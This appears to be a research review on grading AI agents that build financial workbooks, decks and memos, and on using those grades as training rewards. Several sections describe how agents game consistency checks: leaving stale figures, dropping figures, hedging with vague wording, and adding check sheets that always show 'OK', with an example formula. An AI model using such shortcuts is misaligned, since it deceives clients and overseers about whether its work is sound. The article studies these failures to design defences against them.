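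The judges differed even more in how high they scored overall. Claude Sonnet gave the seventh-round decks an average score of 75.5, while Qwen3.8-27B gave them 93.4. Differences between judges accounted for 59% of the variation in that round's scores, and differences between decks for only 14%. The judges also ranked the final decks quite differently, with a median correlation of 0.30 between pairs of judges, excluding Haiku.

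The judges' verdicts on whether to send the decks bear more directly on consistency, because the judges were told not to send a deck as it was if its pages contradicted each other. Three judges would have sent 9 or 10 of the 17 decks, while three others would have sent none. Other defects, such as an unverifiable figure or an obvious layout fault, also ruled out sending a deck, so the judges may not have disagreed about contradictions. The decks had no planted errors or ratings by bankers, so there is no way to tell which judges were right.

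Judges with the same model name sometimes graded the same files differently on a second pass. Claude Opus graded identical decks twice in two of the rounds, and seven of its 34 repeated verdicts changed. Claude Sonnet gave the fifth-round decks an average of 86.8, then gave the same files 73.8 five days later. Gibert and colleagues could not identify the cause. A developer who fixed a contradiction between those two passes could still have seen the average fall by about 13 points.

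They recommend grading everything more than once, comparing systems only under the same judge and settings, and using a shared set of decks to link results whenever the judge changes. They also recommend that human experts check some decks before anyone relies on the absolute scores.

### Dividing the work between code, judge and expert

These results suggest giving each kind of grader the part of the job that it does reliably.

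| Task | Who should do it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing figures once somebody has identified them | Code | It gives the same answer every time and can apply the rounding test exactly |
| Finding and labelling figures in unfamiliar layouts, and turning claims in words into numerical tests | Model judge with tools | Scripts can't anticipate every layout, but the judge has to record where it found each figure |
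| Searching for contradictions that no criterion names | Model judge, in repeated passes | One pass often stops at the first discovery, and many of the reports will be wrong |
| Confirming doubtful contradictions and deciding whether they matter | Expert | The decision depends on the business and on what the client will do with the files |

For the invented bundle, the judge would record the two discount rates and their locations, code would apply the stricter rule for assumptions, and an expert would decide whether the difference of half a percentage point could change the client's decision. As with gates, a contradiction found in the open search should lower the score only after code or an expert has confirmed it.

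Experts shouldn't search for errors unaided. The finance students missed more than half of the reasoning errors, and the loan reviewers described earlier rarely noticed conflicts between files.

An expert also has to check a sample of the bundles that the judge passed. If the expert finds no contradictions in 30 of them, up to about 10% of all passed bundles could still contain one, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 bundles with no contradictions found. Both limits hold only if the expert misses nothing.

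## What happens when agents are trained against these checks?

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader gives the attempt a score called a *reward*, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward attempts more likely. Many methods have the model attempt each task several times, then subtract the group's average reward from each attempt's reward to get its *advantage*. The algorithm makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

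Suppose that a model attempts the invented valuation four times and produces the four bundles from the earlier comparison of averages and gates.

| Attempt | Weighted average | Advantage | Score with a cap of 60 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The invented bundle | 97.0 | +7.95 | 60 | −8.75 |
| The same bundle with only the discount rate wrong | 99.2 | +10.15 | 60 | −8.75 |
| A consistent bundle with ten formatting faults | 95.0 | +5.95 | 95 | +26.25 |
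| A weak bundle that also contradicts itself | 65.0 | −24.05 | 60 | −8.75 |

Training with the weighted average reinforces the two bundles with conflicting discount rates more strongly than the consistent one, while training with the cap reinforces only the consistent one. But because a cap removes partial credit, the model gains nothing from fixing all but one of its contradictions. If all four bundles had contained contradictions, they would all have scored 60, every advantage would have been zero, and the model would have learned nothing. Deducting points for each root cause instead would preserve some of the differences between bundles.

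### BankerToolBench's training experiment

Lau and colleagues tested whether their rubric scores could work as a reward. They trained two small open-weight models, Qwen 3 4B and Qwen 3 32B, on 80 of the benchmark's tasks and kept the other 20 for testing. The only reward was the average rubric score.

The two training methods tried were Dr. GRPO and DPO. Dr. GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same task, as in the table above. DPO takes pairs of attempts at the same task and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one.

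| Score on the 20 test tasks | Before training | After Dr. GRPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | 1% | 13% | 11% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 3% | 12% | 14% |

The results come from a single split of the tasks. Lau and colleagues did not report consistency separately, so the experiment doesn't show whether the trained models' files agreed with each other any better. Much of the gain could have come from learning to produce usable files. Before training, more than half of the attempts scored zero, often because the models failed to produce such files. A model that learns to deliver a rough workbook will earn some points even if nothing in it matches the deck.

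The researchers also looked for *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward in ways its designers didn't intend. They saw more frequent tool use and no signs of hacking, but they say they can't rule it out because their judge, Gandalf, sometimes passes unmet criteria. Gandalf passed 22.7% of the Internal Consistency criteria that human bankers had marked as unmet.

The training setup also gave the models little opportunity to hack the grader. Running the agent and the judge is slow, so Lau and colleagues collected 16 attempts per task from each untrained model and trained only on those. Training could reinforce a shortcut that the untrained model already used, but the model could not try a new one, get rewarded for it and refine it. Longer training on fresh attempts would be a much harder test of the grader.

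### Passing the check without doing better work

Shortcuts that agents already use occasionally are the most likely to spread. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of an open-weight model, gives an equation for this. If a behaviour appears in a share π of attempts and earns *g* more reward than the alternatives, its log-odds grow at a rate proportional to *g* × π × (1 − π). A behaviour spreads if *g* is positive and dies out if *g* is negative, but one that never appears can't grow. The company tested the equation on habits such as unnecessary formatting, not on office files, but the same logic should apply to an agent that learns shortcuts for passing consistency checks.

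The simplest shortcut is to repeat one figure in every file, whether or not it is right. Suppose the client cuts the 2026 revenue forecast from $412 million to $398 million. One attempt leaves $412 million in the workbook, the memo and the deck. Another updates the workbook and the memo but not the deck. A gate that caps scores for contradictions applies only to the second attempt, even though that attempt includes more of the changes the client asked for. A model that often fails to update every file would therefore learn to ignore the client's changes.

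The countermeasure is a correctness criterion that compares the forecast with the client's message and has a cap at least as low as the one for contradictions. For figures with no single right answer, the criterion can require a plausible range and a source, as GAUGE does with its source-linked assumptions file.

An agent can also easily raise its expected reward under a strict gate by stating fewer figures. If each figure that the files share has a 5% chance of a mismatch, a bundle with 12 shared figures has a 54% chance of containing no contradictions. Cutting nine of those figures from the deck raises that chance to 86%. A list of required figures for each file prevents this if a missing figure counts as a failure. The list should come from what the client needs, because a list of everything the workbook contains would reward padding.

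*Vague words* have a similar effect. "Margins in the low twenties" is compatible with both 20.9% and 22%, and "an attractive margin" is compatible with almost any figure. Reflection AI found a related problem when it trained Beam to answer factual questions. The original reward had five levels, based on whether the answer was right and how confident it sounded. The judge inferred confidence from wording, and the model learned to exploit this. The company switched to three levels (correct, abstained and wrong) and had the judge treat hedged answers as abstentions. A consistency check can similarly specify the precision of each required figure and count "low twenties" as missing.

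Finally, an agent can add a *checks sheet that always reports success*. *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026), which introduced MBABench-2.0, describes agents already doing this without any training against a consistency check. In one workbook, the agent set each forecast to the average of the past five years, then checked that the forecast lay between the lowest and highest of those years. An average always lies within that range, so the check could never fail.

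Other workbooks had a master flag that showed "OK" while some of the checks were broken. One such flag used this formula:

```
=IF(COUNTIF(D7:D30,"FAIL")=0,"OK","FAIL")
```

The summary flag counts the cells that contain the word "FAIL". If a check breaks and shows an error such as #VALUE!, the count stays at zero and the flag still shows "OK". Poeltl and colleagues found this kind of false "OK" in dozens of workbooks from several agents. They don't suggest that the agents meant to deceive anyone, and a careless human could easily write the same formula. But if a judge gives credit for a sheet full of "OK"s, training will favour such sheets whether they result from deceit or carelessness. It would also discourage sheets that report their failures, like the self-check page in the Verizon valuation that displayed "FAIL" five times.

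A grader can test the checks by putting a wrong number into a copy of the workbook, then an error value, and seeing whether the flag changes each time.

### The input-change test

Changing a legitimate input is just as informative. In the earlier example, the invented company was worth $1,000 million at a discount rate of 9.5% and growth of 2.5%, which implies a cash flow of $70 million next year. Suppose the deck gives the value as "$1.0bn" and the memo advises the owners to reject the offer of $960 million.

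The grader raises the rate to 10.5% in a copy of the workbook and recalculates. The value should fall to 70 ÷ (0.105 − 0.025) = $875 million. The grader then compares the deck and the memo with the new results.

| Statement | Workbook at 9.5% | Workbook at 10.5% | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deck: "$412m revenue" | $412.4m | $412.4m | Still current |
| Deck: "22% margin" | 20.9% | 20.9% | Unaffected, but wrong before and after |
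| Deck: "$1.0bn" value | $1,000m | $875m | Stale |
| Memo: "10% discount rate" | 9.5% | 10.5% | Stale, and wrong before the change |
| Memo: reject the $960m offer | Reject | Accept | Stale |

If the client asks for a rate of 10.5%, the agent must change the three stale statements. They are not faults in themselves, since nobody expects a finished memo to update itself. The grader can request the new rate and check that the agent corrects all three statements and leaves the revenue alone. This second round makes grading considerably more expensive, so a developer might use it on only a sample of tasks.

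The size of the change matters. At 9.8%, the company is worth $959 million. That still rounds to $1.0 billion, so the deck looks current, but the owners should now accept the offer. The grader should therefore test the recommendation against the workbook's exact value.

If the workbook still shows $1,000 million after the change, the value is probably a typed-in number. One of Lau and colleagues' examples has this problem throughout. They asked GPT-5.4 for an Excel model of a merger in which one software company, Datadog, buys another, PagerDuty. The workbook had to show whether the deal would raise or lower Datadog's earnings per share if Datadog paid in cash, in shares, or half in each. The agent did all the calculations in a Python script and wrote only the results into the workbook. The script defined a function for writing Excel formulas, but the agent never used it. Changing the purchase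 price would therefore have changed nothing else in the workbook. The work scored 22 out of 100.

If the same script had also produced a deck and a memo, all three files would have agreed on delivery. Suppose Datadog then raises its offer, and a banker types the new price into the workbook. The earnings per share don't change, so they still match the deck. A check that compares earnings per share across the files would therefore pass, even though all the results are based on the old price.

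Live formulas don't guarantee that a workbook will still work after a revision either. On one MBABench-2.0 task, a daily financial model covering ten years, Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Cowork app was the only agent to answer all 130 questions correctly. Its workbook still failed the task, partly because it broke when key inputs changed substantially. One of the benchmark's criteria requires a workbook to handle extreme but plausible inputs.

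Agents could learn to game the input-change test too. If the grader always changes the discount rate, an agent can pass by making only that cell live. The grader should vary which input it changes, without announcing the choice. It should also calculate the expected result separately, because a value can change and still be wrong.

### Training with graders of work files

Two recent projects use AI graders to improve agents that produce office files, and each has its own defences against gaming.

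*DUET* (Gao, Pal and colleagues, 2026) improves the grader along with the agent. It changes only their written instructions, not the models' weights, and for the spreadsheet tasks those instructions start out empty. In each round, the agent does some tasks, and the grader scores them and explains its scores. A third agent, the updater, then rewrites the grader's instructions in odd-numbered rounds and the working agent's in even-numbered ones. The updater opens the workbooks itself and treats the grader's report as evidence that may be wrong.

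Gao and colleagues score the final results with each benchmark's own evaluator rather than the evolving grader. On 49 GDPval tasks that require an Excel workbook, training with the evolving grader raised the agent's win rate against human work from 47.6% to 52.2%. Two methods that kept the original grader throughout reached 48.8% and 50.7%, and the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Using GDPval's own evaluator as a fixed grader during training raised the win rate to 54.9%. So a good fixed grader, if the developer has one, may be better than one that evolves.

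They also tested whether the grader would prefer a worse workbook because it looked more complete, using 34 pairs in which the worse workbook had more filled and formatted cells. The grader's agreement with the correct ranking, counting ties as half, rose from 68.4% to 78.5%.

For a separate benchmark of written financial answers, the updater added some consistency checks to the grader's instructions without being told to. The grader must recompute derived figures, check that no quantity has two different values, and compare numbers in the text with those in the tables. These checks apply within one document, and Gao and colleagues did not measure whether separate files agreed. Claude Opus 4.8 also served as the agent, grader and updater in the main experiments, so all three could miss the same errors.

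Reflection AI trained Beam on professional tasks from many industries, often with several output files in different formats. An agentic judge scores each rubric criterion, and the reward is 1 if the total reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. An attempt with contradictions can still reach the threshold. With a threshold of 80 and no gates, the first three attempts in the table at the start of this section would all receive 1, so the reward would not favor the consistent one.

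Most of the company's defences operate before training starts. One set of AI attackers gets the task and its rubric and looks for ways to earn points without doing the work. Another set gets only the task and looks for ambiguities and unintended shortcuts. A rubric judge then checks whether the files meet the criteria, and a goal judge checks whether the same files achieve what the client wanted. If the two judges disagree, the rubric may be open to gaming. For example, a memo that avoids all figures might satisfy a rubric that only forbids contradictions, but the goal judge should notice that the owners can't use it to decide on the offer.

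During training, an *integrity judge* examines the files and the agent's log. It sets the reward to zero if the agent earned credit, or tried to, through a shortcut such as citing unsupported sources or trying to influence the grader. Later audits look for tricks the judge missed, and Reflection AI removes any task with a credible exploit until the task is repaired. This is the more thorough of the two approaches, but the company's account gives no figures for how often each defence worked or whether agreement between files improved.

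### Can an imperfect grader be good enough?

Every grader described so far makes errors, so it matters how much error training can tolerate. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) studied this in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, using short programming problems with three tests each. They deliberately corrupted the reliable reward that these tests provided. All three researchers work at Handshake AI, the company behind BankerToolBench.

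In the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3 8B with several attempts per problem. With a fixed probability, they reversed the test results for all the attempts at a problem, turning passes into fails and fails into passes. They redrew these errors each time the model returned to a problem. Without errors, the trained model scored 0.890 on new problems. Its score stayed within one percentage point of that with error rates of up to 20%, was about two points lower at 30%, and fell substantially at 40%. The uncertainty is larger than the small differences, though, and at 20% the true loss could be almost three points.

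The reason is that random errors partly cancel out. Reversing all the results for a problem turns each advantage *A* into −*A*. If this happens with probability *p*, the average advantage is

(1 − *p*) × *A* − *p* × *A* = (1 − 2*p*) × *A*

If a check is wrong 20% of the time, the training signal is on average 60% as strong as it would be with an error-free check, but it still points in the right direction. At an error rate of 50%, the signal disappears.

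A grader of bundles will seldom reverse the results of a whole group of attempts. If it misreads one deck, it misjudges only that attempt, which changes how the attempt ranks against the others. Plesner and colleagues also tested errors in individual attempts. At an error rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 when they reversed whole groups and 0.900 without errors. Only two runs had individual errors, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

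Systematic errors are a bigger concern, and Plesner and colleagues say that their controlled experiments do not model persistent blind spots. Suppose that 20% of an agent's contradictions are in charts and that the cap lowers the score by 40 points. A grader that misses a random 20% of contradictions deducts an average of 32 points for each one, wherever it is. A grader that can't read charts also misses 20% at first, but it deducts 40 points for each contradiction elsewhere and nothing for those in charts. As the agent learns to avoid the contradictions that lower its score, those in charts make up a growing share of the ones that remain, and the grader's miss rate approaches 100%. The agent may even learn to move doubtful figures into charts.

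Plesner and colleagues came closer to this situation when they replaced the tests with model judges. The trained model's best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge but only 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. With the smaller judge, the score later fell to 0.652 while the reward from the judge kept rising. That pattern is typical of a model learning to score well with its grader rather than do the task better. However, each judge had only one run, and the rewards and the true scores come from different problems, so the experiment doesn't prove that the model exploited a particular weakness.

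Lau and colleagues cite this research for a training threshold of about 85% accuracy, which Gandalf exceeds overall. But Plesner and colleagues write that they do not establish any accuracy threshold. Gandalf's accuracy on Internal Consistency criteria was 84.9%, just below the cited threshold. More importantly, a single accuracy figure doesn't show whether errors are random or systematic.

I think training can therefore tolerate random misreadings, but blind spots could ruin it. A developer can look for blind spots by planting contradictions of every kind, including some in charts, footnotes and text boxes, and measuring the grader's miss rate for each kind. It is best to repeat this during training with files from the latest version of the agent, and to have a different grader or a human expert score some of those files. If the training reward rises while the independent scores stall, the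 agent is probably learning to satisfy the grader instead of the client.
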